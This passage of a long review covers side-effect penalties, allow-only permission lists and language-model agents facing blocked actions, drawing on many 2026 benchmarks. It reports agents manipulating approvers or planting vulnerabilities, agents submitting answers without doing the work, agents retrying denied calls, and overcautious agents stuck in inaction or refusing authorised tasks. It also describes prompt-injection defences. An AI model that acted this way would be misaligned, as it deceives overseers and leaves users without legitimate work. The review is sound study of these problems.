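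Overman and Bayati tried this on a text adventure game in which people had labelled the unethical choices. An agent that always took the safest action averaged a reward of 35.0, while an unrestricted one averaged 54.0 but committed violations on 21.5% of steps. With a target violation rate of 10%, the adjusted agent earned 49.0 and violated on 10.9% of steps. The tradeoff was much worse on 300 real software issues, where the unrestricted agent often had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability. That agent solved 29.0% of the issues but delivered a vulnerable patch for 55.0%. Always choosing the least thorough patch solved 12.0% with no planted vulnerabilities, and a 5% target raised the share solved only to 14.3%.

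The method also depends on harm occurring and being noticed, because the controller keeps lowering λ until something goes wrong. That is tolerable when the harm is rudeness in a game. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method suits rare catastrophes less well, and it would do little for an author who chose an allow-only list to protect an irreplaceable vase.

### When other people's changes count

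So far the robot has been alone in the building. Turner's penalty, in its plain form, applies to any unlisted change the robot observes, whoever caused it. Suppose a cleaner is going to open three unlisted doors. Standing still then scores −1.5 instead of 0. If the robot can keep the cleaner out by locking one door, which is itself an unlisted effect, it loses only 0.5, so it does better by 1.0 if it interferes.

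Turner calls an agent *clingy* when it prevents other people's effects as well as its own. He adds that, if the penalty is large relative to the reward, the easiest plan may be to put the relevant objects into some kind of protected stasis and do the task around them. The hard rule in the previous section becomes impossible to satisfy when something unlisted changes by itself, whereas a penalty gives the agent a motive to prevent the change.

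Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, called clinginess the most damning of the problems. In a comment on Turner's post, he argued that a safeguard should not ruin an AI that already shares our goals, but whitelisting would make such an AI try to reduce the impact of everything in the universe. He also argued that if the penalty covers only immediate effects, the agent incurs no penalty if every vase falls over after it has finished. If the penalty covers later effects too, the agent may hold everything still or undo its own success. For example, it might cure a patient and then kill them, because a living patient would go on to cause many unlisted changes.

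Another commenter suggested an *inaction baseline*. The agent estimates what would have happened if it had done nothing, and is penalised only for unlisted changes missing from that estimate. It would then receive no penalty for the cleaner's three doors. Turner replied that a basic version wouldn't quite work, because people react to what the agent does. If the cleaner opens a fourth door to let the robot through, the robot is still penalised, because that door would have stayed shut if the robot had done nothing. He thought the underlying mistake was to ignore people's freedom to respond to the agent, since restricting that freedom is a side effect too. He later devised a baseline that doesn't penalise the agent for people's reactions, but found that the agent can then avoid the penalty by threatening or manipulating a person into doing the damage.

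Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), penalise interference with others directly. In their example, an oily truck drives to a factory through land where a beaver and a raccoon live, and the animals can't enter any square it has dirtied. The straight route makes all three of the animals' possible goals unreachable. A plan that cleans up to three squares on the way makes only one unreachable, so the planner prefers it. A robot under this rule would have a reason not to lock the cleaner out. But someone has to list the goals worth protecting, and a forgotten goal is as unprotected as a vase missing from a forbid-list.

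Designers who use an inaction baseline must also decide when the imagined inaction begins. If it begins at the start of the task, the agent may undo its work. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls, and then puts it back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A *stepwise* baseline, in which the inaction begins at the current step, removes this incentive, but it also removes some good ones. For example, if a robot opens the front door and the wind may then knock over a vase, the robot is penalised for that risk when it opens the door, and gains nothing under this baseline by closing the door afterwards.

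*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline, partly because it ensures that inaction is never penalised. This removes the robot's reason to lock out the cleaner, but it also means the robot can always avoid a penalty by not doing its errand. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing isn't even safe for an agent driving a car on a motorway.

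They also expect agents to favour inaction more as their predictions improve. Where small causes have large effects, almost anything a robot does makes the future differ from the one in which it stood still. A robot with a crude model misses most of these differences, but one with an excellent physics engine predicts them all and is penalised for them all unless somebody has told it which ones matter.

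### Permissions the list still lacks

Turner wrote that an incomplete whitelist means "missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior". This holds only while the penalty outweighs the reward. He thought the missed opportunities could be serious, and that such a list might leave people stuck in a future that was tolerable but worse than it could have been, so he wanted a way to extend the list after training. An agent that notices one transition blocking many otherwise rewarding plans could propose adding it.

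Turner also wanted the agent to be indifferent to the answer, so that it has no reason to manipulate the person deciding. A plain reward-maximiser would not be indifferent. In the errand with two unlisted effects, the robot stays put and gains nothing without approval, but gains 0.8 if the user approves both effects. It would gain just as much if it got that approval by playing down what is in the box. Turner gave no method for making the agent indifferent.

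His later work doesn't need a list of permitted changes. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) uses *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue some other goal. With only one such goal, generated at random, the agent finished its task and avoided many side effects. The designer still has to choose the penalty weight λ.

### Penalties in training

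Turner has since rejected an assumption behind this arithmetic, that a reward function specifies an agent's goal. He now thinks that reward mainly determines how training changes the agent, and that the agent need not come to pursue it. The thresholds above are still exact for a planner that computes the best policy for a given reward. For a trained neural network, they show only which behaviour the training favours, and experiments are needed to find out what the network learns.

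According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers working on language-model agents have mostly looked for unrequested effects when evaluating a finished agent. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, are among those who apply penalties during training. Their method makes several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When every attempt fails, all of them get the same reward for success, so the agent can't learn from it. A penalty may then be the only signal left, and the easiest way to avoid it is to stop acting, which Li and Shi call the "inaction trap". When they trained with a penalty and no reward for success, the agent's success rate fell to zero in every run.

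With both signals, the agent kept working. On a benchmark of computer-terminal tasks, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. The small model solved only around a tenth of these tasks with or without the penalty, so this benchmark can't show whether the penalty reduces success much. On simpler administration and customer-service tasks, success stayed high and violations fell almost to zero.

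Li and Shi used a forbid-list with penalties instead of bans, penalising specific actions that a program could recognise as bad, such as a destructive command. A whitelist with penalties would penalise everything its author left out, including many useful actions, so doing nothing would compare more favourably with acting.

Penalties can make a system passive even when each one looks small. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a language model trained with separate penalties for echoing, repetition, lack of variety and empty answers. Together they outweighed the positive rewards, which were typically between 0.1 and 0.8, and the model fell back on echoing simple text, even though echoing was itself penalised. The developers cut the penalties by 60 to 75% to restore the balance. They recommend keeping the combined maximum penalty below half of a typical positive reward. In the switch example, that would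 cap the total at 0.5 for a reward of 1, so the robot would always set out, whatever it had to break on the way.

Even a well-aimed penalty can make agents less useful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) penalised language-model agents for doing one another favours that harmed a third party. The harmful share fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of tasks on which the agents helped also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

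## What do today's agents do when a needed action is blocked?

When a needed action is blocked, agents built on language models mostly keep working until they run out of time or submit something that doesn't do what the task required. A planner with a complete map can work out that its list of allowed actions leaves no route to the goal, and then stop, but these agents have no such map. The main evidence comes from *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), which used Boundary-Bench to test coding agents on computers locked down with common company restrictions.

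### Coding agents on a locked-down computer

Davidovich and colleagues tested twelve pairings of a model with a harness, the program that runs the model's commands and returns the results. Each pairing attempted each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times at each of three levels of restriction. The tasks include recovering lost work in a code repository and training an image classifier. At the open level, the agent had administrator rights, could reach the whole internet and write to any folder. At the middle level, it lost only the administrator rights. The strictest level removed further privileges and added two allow-only lists, one of 205 internet domains and one of the few folders the agent could write to. The operating system enforced these restrictions. Nobody told the agents about them, and they saw only ordinary error messages, such as one for a read-only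 folder.

At the strictest level, every pairing solved fewer tasks and cost more to run. Success rates fell by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 points (Claude Sonnet 5), and costs rose by between 16.0% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 167.3% (Grok 4.5).

Seven of the 89 tasks had become impossible. Six told the agent to write to a folder that was now read-only, and the seventh needed a file from a website that wasn't on the list. Like the blocked switch errand, each was a reasonable instruction that the environment didn't allow. For the other 82 tasks, Davidovich and colleagues confirmed that a permitted solution existed, either by running the benchmark's own solution under the restrictions or by writing a new one. Success rates fell less on these tasks, by between 2.4 and 13.5 points.

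The impossible tasks also account for much of Grok 4.5's cost. Based on its costs with and without those seven tasks, one attempt at each cost about $48 in total at the strictest level, compared with $1.30 at the open level. Its costs on the 82 solvable tasks rose by 68%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the same share of the solvable tasks, 79.3%, but spent about $7 on the impossible ones. Two agents can therefore be equally good at finding a permitted route but spend very different amounts when none exists.

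The restrictions did little damage when the benchmark's own solution still worked. On the 50 of 82 solvable tasks where it did, average success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the other 32, the agent had to do something different, and success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Someone writing a list can therefore learn a good deal about its likely effect by first running a known solution under it.

Some agents finished those 32 tasks by another permitted route. Their runs took 36% more time and used 70% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) than successful runs by the same pairing on the same task at the open level.

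Davidovich and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on building a compiler and training an image classifier, with 100 runs of each task at the open level and 100 at the strictest. From the open level to the strictest, the success rate stayed at 84% for the compiler but fell from 90% to 29% for the classifier. The median cost of a run roughly tripled on both tasks, and failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

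### Is "paralysis" the right word?

Davidovich and colleagues sorted the runs on the 82 solvable tasks by how they ended. They counted a failed run as a timeout if it used at least 95% of its time limit, as an early stop if it was among the shortest tenth of runs on its task, and as a wrong solution otherwise.

| Level of restriction | Solved | Ran out of time | Wrong solution | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
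| Open | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| No administrator rights | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

About 59% of the extra failures at the strictest level were timeouts, and 37% were wrong solutions. The four model-harness pairings that used Terminus-2 accounted for most of the extra timeouts, while the extra failures from OpenAI's models were almost all wrong solutions.

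Most of the agents in these runs stayed busy, so their behavior was closer to livelock, where a system keeps acting without making progress, than to paralysis. Raman and Kress-Gazit's robot, wandering among its four rooms, is a similar case. The difference matters to the user because a coding agent in this state uses up its budget, and a wrong solution may look like a finished job.

The categories are based on how long a run lasted, though, and not on what the agent reported. An agent that tried for half its time limit and then told the user that a website was blocked would count as producing a wrong solution. The table therefore shows that agents rarely give up quickly, but they may give up later more often than it suggests.

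Errors in the benchmark also caused a few apparent failures. In one task the agents had to build a database program, and the original checker looked for it only where an administrator would have installed it. That checker passed none of the 36 runs at the strictest level, while a corrected one passed 80.6% of them. The table includes such corrections, but the losses given above for individual pairings do not, so those losses are slightly too high.

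### How much is due to the lists?

Only some of the restrictions in Boundary-Bench are allow-only lists, and they may not be the ones that lowered success most. On the solvable tasks, success fell by 5.6 points when agents lost administrator rights and by only another 1.8 when the network list, the folder list and the extra privilege limits were added. These three were added at once, so their separate effects are unknown. Four of the twelve pairings did slightly better at the strictest level than at the middle one, which suggests that differences of a point or two are noise.

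The lists may have had more effect on cost. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, the average cost relative to the open level was 1.75 times as high without administrator rights and 2.59 times as high at the strictest level. The extra failures at the strictest level, compared with the level without administrator rights, were all timeouts or early stops, mostly timeouts. Wrong solutions stayed at 15.5%.

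Davidovich and colleagues present their results as a spread rather than a ranking, with three attempts per task and no confidence intervals for the differences between pairings of model and harness. The results depend on the harness as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 71.9% of the tasks at the open level in its usual harness but 34.5% in another company's.

The choice of tasks also limits the results. Terminal-Bench now has a harder third version because many of its earlier tasks no longer distinguished between the leading models. Davidovich and colleagues deliberately did not add internet domains to the allowlist for particular tasks, so an allowlist written with these tasks in mind would probably have blocked fewer needed actions.

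### Trying the same thing again

At the strictest level, 2,051 runs had complete enough records for Davidovich and colleagues to count every denial. Only 675 of these, about a third, contained a blocked action. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 network denials, and one had 171. Runs that were denied a privilege averaged 1.4 privilege denials, and runs that tried to write to a read-only folder had exactly one write denial each. About 62% of all network denials were repeat attempts to reach a site that the list had already blocked in the same run, based on a rough matching of destinations.

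Some of these repeated requests may not be deliberate, because package installers retry failed downloads automatically and the records can't separate those retries from the agent's own. The kind of error also seems to matter. Agents never repeated an operation after an error that looked final, such as the one for a read-only folder, but a failed web request can look temporary.

Runs with a denied action also failed more often. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, agents succeeded in 66.2% of the runs without a denial and 46.7% of those with one. Davidovich and colleagues warn against concluding that denials caused the failures, since harder tasks may produce more of both.

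Agents also repeat blocked calls when a guard checks each tool call. Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on customer-service tasks with a guard that returned only a notice that the denied call had not run. The guard blocked 983 calls, covering only 620 distinct actions. After 30% of denials, the agent's next attempt at the action was an identical call, which the guard also denied. In a similar test of two small open models, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that agents succeeded in at most 21% of the episodes that included a blocked action.

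### Do agents notice that a task has become impossible?

Nobody had told the agents in Boundary-Bench about the restrictions, which partly excuses them for carrying on. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, gave agents a much better chance to notice. They took tasks with a fixed set of tools and removed the tools that every successful run had used. They told the agents to judge whether each task was feasible before starting and to answer with a stop signal if it wasn't. Two people checked a sample of 283 of these tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible.

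All nine models in the main comparison still carried on with many of these tasks. GPT-5.5 did so on 23.5% of them and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 73.9%. Runs that carried on and failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped. Larger models weren't reliably better, since the rate fell with size in one model family and rose in another.

The rate was much lower when one model planned the task and another carried it out, between 2.6% and 19.6% depending on the pair. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to name the tools it needs before anything runs, so a missing tool shows up sooner. That would give the agent some of the benefit the switch robot gets from planning its whole errand while still in its corner.

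Some agents answered without doing the work. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 impossible tasks that agents had apparently solved, and in 91 the agent had given a final answer without calling any of the required tools. The tasks came from public benchmarks, so the models may have memorised the answers. (The overall rate is unclear, because the paper gives the same count for apparent successes as for all runs that carried on, including those it treats as failures.) Similarly, in 13 runs of the Boundary-Bench task that needed an unreachable file, the agent submitted the correct number anyway and the checker accepted it. On a task whose answer isn't public, an agent that did this would probably be wrong, and its user might not find out.

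Agents may also realise too late that they will fail. *BAGEN* (2026) tracked models' predictions of whether they could still finish within a budget, including on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this figure dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. These agents lacked budget, not permission, but the pattern fits the timeouts in Boundary-Bench.

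A clear notice can instead make agents stop, even when nothing blocks the action. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents had to check how much disk space was free on a server that displayed a notice denying them access. The login worked, and nothing prevented the check. Some runs also included an instruction stating that the server's owner had authorised the check. Even in those runs, agents running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, gave more weight to the notice and stopped.

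If the owner really had agreed, those agents refused a harmless task, although trusting the server over an unverified claim is reasonable. The bare error messages in Boundary-Bench may therefore have encouraged agents to keep trying, and the same agents might have stopped sooner if told that a rule had caused the errors.

### One refusal near the start

In most Boundary-Bench tasks, a block closed one way of doing the job and left others open. But a block on an early step that everything else depends on can end the whole task. When Sankar and colleagues tried their guard on medical tasks, the agents had permission to read records but not to change them, and the guard denied the step that registers a patient. Most of the agents' later calls then failed because the patient didn't exist. Success on legitimate medical tasks fell from 45.9% to 0.3%.

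The guard stopped 36,511 calls in these legitimate medical tasks, compared with 15,291 in legitimate tasks from the six other areas combined. Someone using the denial log to repair the permissions would find thousands of errors about missing patients, although the first denial in each run was the one to look at. Across all seven areas, agents solved 1,918 cases without the guard and failed them with it. In 992 of these, the first call the guard stopped was an attempt to register a patient.

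Permitting registration might not have been enough, because the agents' read-only permissions also ruled out other changes to records. With the guard, success on legitimate tasks fell to zero in travel, finance and legal tasks, where registration played no part. In telecom tasks, which rarely required the agent to change anything, success was 75.1% without the guard and 75.3% with it. All five models were fairly small, but a stronger one could not have registered a patient under these permissions either.

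A badly written rule can block a task even earlier. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written company policies into checks on tool calls. One rule it drafted for a shop's customer-service agent blocked certain tools until the agent had authenticated the customer. The blocked tools included the two that the agent needs for authentication, because it authenticates customers by looking up their accounts. Under that rule no conversation could have got past its opening, which is blocking in Ramadge and Wonham's sense. The same circularity appeared in 4 of the 53 draft rules for the shop. The system detected the problem and removed the two tools from the rule before using it.

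### Approvals that never come

A guard can also hold a legitimate call pending some condition and then never release it. Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) found many such cases in *TACT-Bench*, which simulates a shop. The benchmark mainly tests whether customers can talk an agent into breaking the shop's rules, but it also includes legitimate requests. They ran six models on the legitimate requests with each of two guards, with 1,242 runs per guard. Tool-Guard applies fixed checks to the proposed call and the shop's database. Policy-Guard has a language model read the whole conversation and complete a checklist before the agent can change anything. When either guard blocks a call, it returns an explanation and a permitted next step.

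Policy-Guard blocked at least one call in 307 of the legitimate runs (24.7%). It blocked 322 calls that the tasks authorised. Of these, 175 went through later, once the agent had completed a step such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation. The other 147 never went through, and 100 of the 101 runs they occurred in failed. Tool-Guard blocked calls in only 32 legitimate runs, and the tasks had authorised none of those calls.

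Some of the 100 failures would probably have happened without Policy-Guard, because the number of legitimate runs that failed rose by only 83, from 91 with no guard to 174 with Policy-Guard. When customers tried to manipulate the agent, a forbidden or unauthorised action went through in 6.6% of runs with Policy-Guard, 8.4% with Tool-Guard and 17.3% with neither. Policy-Guard treats a change as forbidden until the conversation shows that it is allowed, though it is not a fixed list. A call can wait indefinitely if the agent never produces what the checklist requires.

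An airline example in *NOMOS* shows an agent handling a block better. A customer confirmed a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a data format error, and the agent tried again without asking the customer again. The system blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the customer's confirmation. The agent then told the customer that an automated check had stopped the booking. The customer still had no ticket, but the agent passed the case to a human colleague and named the rule responsible.

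## How complete can a list be made?

An author can write a nearly complete list for a short task whose needs are clear from the request. This is much harder when some needs become clear only during the task. In two sets of measurements from 2026, AI models that wrote a separate list for each task left out something the task needed in 11% to 21% of cases. Those lists named tools or types of access. A list of effects, like the switch robot's, has more to cover because one action can have many effects.

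### Why authors miss harmless effects

Much of what an agent changes has nothing to do with its goal. A robot's wheels wear down and its motor makes noise. An agent that summarises an inbox may mark the messages as read. Few people would think to list these side effects as allowed, but a strict allow-only rule forbids every unlisted change that the agent's model of the world includes.

Other effects are acceptable only under certain conditions. For instance, the robot may open a "revertible" door if it closes the door afterward. Whoever writes the specification has to include the condition, and conditions have exceptions. Closing the door doesn't help, for example, if the cat got out while it was open.

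Lists also go out of date when somebody delivers a fourth box or installs a new door. A list can become incomplete even in an unchanged building if the agent starts to divide up the world differently. Suppose a software update makes the robot treat a door's latch as a separate feature. Opening the door now also changes the latch, so a list that frees only the door no longer permits the robot to open it.

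Software has the same problem. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an access-control system in which a user can grant access to credit card transactions either by month or by how recent they are. Suppose an agent has permission to read January's transactions and asks for the last five. The application may treat these as unrelated permissions and refuse, even if all five took place in January.

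### How far does the qualification problem apply?

In *Circumscription*, the computer scientist John McCarthy describes a related difficulty, the *qualification problem*. A full statement of when an action will succeed needs an impractical number of conditions. To cross a river in a rowboat, a traveller needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other, and someone can always think of another condition to add. In the section *Missionaries and Cannibals*, McCarthy imagines someone who hears a puzzle about crossing a river by boat and proposes using a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one. When told the intended solution, this person objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

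McCarthy's qualification problem concerns whether an action will work, while an allow-only list concerns whether the user would accept the action's effects. A rowboat may be sound, for example, but belong to a neighbour who doesn't lend it. The qualification problem therefore doesn't prove that every list of permissions must be incomplete, but it does make two parts of writing one harder.

An allow-only list is hard to complete partly because conditional permissions need further conditions. "The robot may open the door if it closes it again" needs conditions about cats, draughts and sleeping children. The list's author must also predict what the agent will need. If a traveller is allowed to cross a river by rowboat and the boat leaks, he may need to borrow a bucket or walk to a bridge, but an author who expected the boat to float will have permitted neither. The paper on *Sapien*, a policy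 engine that checks sequences of tool calls, describes the same problem in software, where a task can fail because a broken tool requires a workaround that nobody foresaw when writing the policy.

McCarthy's remedy, *circumscription*, assumes that the only things with a given property are those that must have it given the known facts. A program can apply this to the property "prevents the use of the boat". If its facts don't imply that an oar is missing or that there is some other obstacle, it concludes that it can use the boat.

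This rule can produce either default for permissions. Applying it to the property "forbidden" gives a forbid-list, because only what the author said was forbidden is then forbidden. Applying it to "permitted" gives an allow-only list. The logic alone doesn't determine which one an author should choose.

McCarthy also warns that in life the assumption is only "a rule of conjecture", though it is safe in a puzzle, where by convention nothing exists beyond what is mentioned or implied. A program can look for more facts before acting on a conjecture, but an agent with a fixed list can't resolve a missing permission this way, because the effect stays forbidden until somebody edits the list.

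A fixed set of software tools is more like the puzzle than the riverbank, because an author can at least name every tool. The author still has to work out which ones a task will need.

### Coverage per call and per task

Coverage can mean the share of calls that a list permits, or the share of tasks in which it permits every call. Shavit (2026) measured both in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. Researchers use AgentDojo to test defences against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

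Shavit had GPT-5.2 read each user's request and the catalogue of available tools, then write a plan naming the tools the task would need. The model saw no tool output, so an attacker couldn't influence the plan. The plans named 4.1 tools on average, from catalogues of 11 to 28. Shavit then compared the plans with recorded runs in which an older model, GPT-4o, had attempted the tasks with no restrictions and no attacks.

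The plans covered 91.5% of the calls, but they covered every call in only 84.9% of the runs. Used as allow-only lists, they would have blocked 16.2% of legitimate tasks. The 95% confidence interval is wide (9.6% to 23.7%) because this part of the test had only 76 tasks.

If each call had the same independent chance of being missing from the plan, far fewer runs would have had full coverage. The runs were three to five calls long, and for a run of four calls the share would be

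0.915⁴ ≈ 0.70

or 70%, compared with the 84.9% that Shavit found. The omissions therefore cluster in certain tasks. With four calls per run, 100 runs would contain 400 calls, of which the plans would miss 34. Those 34 calls fall in only about 15 runs, or more than two in each. One likely reason is that an agent calls the same missing tool several times, for example to read one chat channel after another.

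These figures come from runs of three to five calls, so they don't show how coverage changes in longer tasks. If omissions were independent across calls, only 17% of twenty-call tasks would have full coverage (0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.17). If the chance of a gap didn't depend on a task's length, the figure would still be 85%. The number of calls may matter less than the number of different permissions a task needs. An agent that reads twenty emails needs the same permission twenty times, while one that books a trip may need a new permission at almost every step.

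A gap in coverage doesn't always make a task fail, because the agent may find another permitted route. Shavit's test replayed recorded runs, so it couldn't show whether an agent would have adapted. With no restrictions, the recorded agent completed 67.1% of all tasks, including 60.1% that it completed without making a call the list would have blocked. That is a loss of 7.0 percentage points, so the agent had already failed more than half of the tasks the list would have blocked.

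The *Sapien* experiments ran agents live on the same benchmark, with a list of allowed tools that a model wrote for each task. Across four newer models, the lists reduced the number of completed tasks by between zero and two out of 97. The agents could see their lists and stopped when they needed an unlisted tool, so the lists blocked only one call in all these runs. A list author who looked only at the log of denied calls would have concluded that the lists had almost no gaps.

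Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested models on descriptions of invented office tasks. People had labelled the permissions each task needed, so this second measurement avoids the question of alternative routes. Claude Haiku 4.5 left out a needed permission in 11% of tasks, and RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model trained for this purpose, did so in 21%. Nothing new came up during the tasks, so every omission was a failure to infer the needed permissions from the description. RoBERTa-large's omissions were spread over twelve different permissions, so adding one or two common permissions wouldn't fix most of them.

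These studies measure different things, so it is hard to say how complete lists are in general. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege, and recommends measuring false denials and user burden as well as attacks prevented.

### Needs that appear halfway through a task

In one AgentDojo task, a user asks an agent to carry out an emailed to-do list. In the *Sapien* experiments, the model writing the allow-only list left out the tool for sending email. It reasoned that the user hadn't asked for any emails and that permitting them would risk leaking data. The task failed because one item on the to-do list required a reply. The model's choice was sensible given the request, which gave no sign that a reply would be needed.

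If the list had permitted email just in case, it would have had to permit every other tool for the same reason, because a to-do list can include any task. *Sapien* instead writes that part of the policy only after the agent has read the to-do list.

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to revise its plan as it goes. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this, with an average of 7.1 steps and 33 available tools. For example, a shop's website may ask the agent to log in before paying, and the agent may then need a one-time code from the user's email.

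Li and colleagues tested a filter that chooses tools at the start of each task and removes the rest. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 53.3% to 8.3%, even without an attack, because the filter removed tools that looked unnecessary for the original request but that the agent needed later. On AgentDojo, the same kind of filter had left GPT-4o's success rate roughly unchanged.

Updating the permissions during the task helped some models, but not enough. Progent, a system that revises which tools the agent may use as it works, reached 25.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 51.7% for the unrestricted agent. With GPT-4o it reached only 6.7%. Li and colleagues found that Progent's mistakes built up over a long run until it was blocking almost every useful tool, so in this case at least, longer tasks made the gaps worse.

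*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) argues that policies written before deployment don't scale to open-ended tasks because they depend on complete rules. It includes in this group AC4A and CaMeL, a system that turns the request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data. In the paper's tests, which included prompt-injection attacks, CaMeL using Qwen3-235B completed between 51% and 74% of tasks in AgentDojo's four areas. It completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. IPIGuard, which restricts the agent to a graph of tool calls planned in advance, completed at most about 12% in any AgentDyn area, while unrestricted agents completed between 31% and 69%.

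Incomplete lists probably don't explain all of that loss. MetaPermit applies a few general rules about how a call relates to the user's request, without a list of permitted actions for each task, yet it completed 9% to 36% of tasks in the AgentDyn areas. Every AgentDyn task includes a useful instruction from a third party, such as the shop's request to log in, and a guard may wrongly classify it as an attack. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so a missing permission was harder to resolve than it might be in practice.

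AgentDyn shows how badly advance permissions can work when needs appear midway, but not how often that happens in ordinary use, because every task was designed to include such needs. The *Sapien* experiments also used Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks that take dozens of turns and offer more than 600 tools. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, *Sapien*'s policies came within 4% of the unrestricted agent's success rate. On a sample of 20 tasks, agents limited to a plain list of tools did worse than unrestricted agents with at least three of four models. These results suggest that someone can write workable permissions for a long task in advance, provided the request reveals most of what the task needs or the policy can wait for the missing information.

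### Fine and coarse entries

An author also has to decide how much each entry covers. A calendar permission might cover one day or a whole year. In AC4A, each application arranges its data in a tree, such as year, month and day, and permission for one branch covers everything below it. Suppose an agent needs to read a calendar from 1 January to 15 February 2026. Granting permission by the day takes 46 entries. Granting it by the month takes two, but the agent can then also read the last 13 days of February.

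The application's developer must also choose how precisely to check each request. If the check rounds requests up to whole months, it will refuse an agent with permission for exactly those 46 days, because it requires permission for all of February.

Coarse entries can come to permit more without anybody editing them. If a developer adds the user's working hours below each day in the tree, existing permissions for a day also cover those hours. This keeps old permissions working, but the user may never have agreed to share that information. Coarse entries can also permit more than the user intended from the start. Sharma and Grossman describe a user who grants an agent write access to a date so that it can change one event. That access also allows the agent to delete another event on the same date.

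Fine-grained entries need more upkeep, because someone has to record which permissions each function or part of a web page requires and keep that record current. Sharma and Grossman call this the most significant practical limitation of their system, AC4A. They wrote a working record for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but a change to the page could make it out of date. The agent might then be unable to see elements it should see. AC4A also leaves visible any web page element that no rule mentions, so the agent might see elements it shouldn't.

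More detailed entries also give the author more to get wrong. One *Sapien* policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Another blocked an update to a rent "standing order" because the system had stored it as a one-time payment. In both cases the author permitted the right kind of action but described it too narrowly.

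In Shavit's test, adding limits on call arguments, such as who may receive a message, reduced the attack success rate from 10.2% to 5.5%, but raised the share of legitimate tasks with at least one flagged call from 16.2% to 32.9%. The requests often didn't contain enough information to set such limits, and 61% of the steps in the plans left the arguments unrestricted.

Still, a coarse list can permit less than a detailed one in practice. According to the *Sapien* paper, a model that can only allow or forbid a whole tool often forbids a sensitive one, because allowing it would permit any use of it throughout the task. If the model can limit email to one named person, it may allow email that it would otherwise forbid. This is one reason *Sapien*'s detailed policies did better than plain lists of tools on the longer tasks.

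A broad entry can also work well if its author has checked what it covers. Shavit sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by hand and let agents use the 44 that only read the user's own data, whether or not the plan mentioned them. The share of legitimate tasks that were blocked fell from 16.2% to 8.8%. The attack success rate stayed at 9.6%, with an attack counted as stopped if the list blocked its first harmful step. Shavit left the tool for fetching web pages out of the 44 because an agent can leak data through the address it requests. The entry's safety depends on the assumption that reading the user's data does no harm until the agent writes or sends something.

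### Can a list cover a narrow, stable task?

Many agents do only one job, and an author can cover most of what such an agent needs. *Sapien* accepts that fixed policies suit single-purpose agents, because developers know in advance what these agents are for. Li and colleagues point out that an agent asked to pay a particular bill can predict both calls it needs, one to read the file and one to send the money. The small losses in the live AgentDojo runs support this, as do the telecom tasks of Sankar and colleagues, where a strict guard did not reduce success.

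For a repeated task, the author can also find gaps by trial. Each time the agent stalls because the list lacks a harmless permission, the author adds it and runs the task again. If 100 runs in a row need nothing new, the author can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of future runs will need a new permission, since a list with gaps in 3% of runs would get through 100 without a stall only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). This assumes that future runs resemble past ones, so the author has to restart the count if a website is redesigned or a new tool is introduced.

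A list built up this way contains everything that any of the runs needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that a single set of permissions that covers every supported task will often exceed what any one of them requires. The excess is small if the runs are nearly identical and grows as the job includes more kinds of task, so an author who wants a list to be both complete and tight has to keep the job narrow.

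The agent's tools must also be narrow, because an agent allowed to use a general tool such as a shell can do almost anything, even when its job is simple. In the Toolathlon experiments, *Sapien*'s developers removed a tool for running Python code from every agent, including the unrestricted ones, and required *Sapien*'s policies to name the terminal commands an agent could run. Removing the Python tool affected a handful of tasks in which agents would otherwise have used it for calculations.

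## Can the agent ask its way out?

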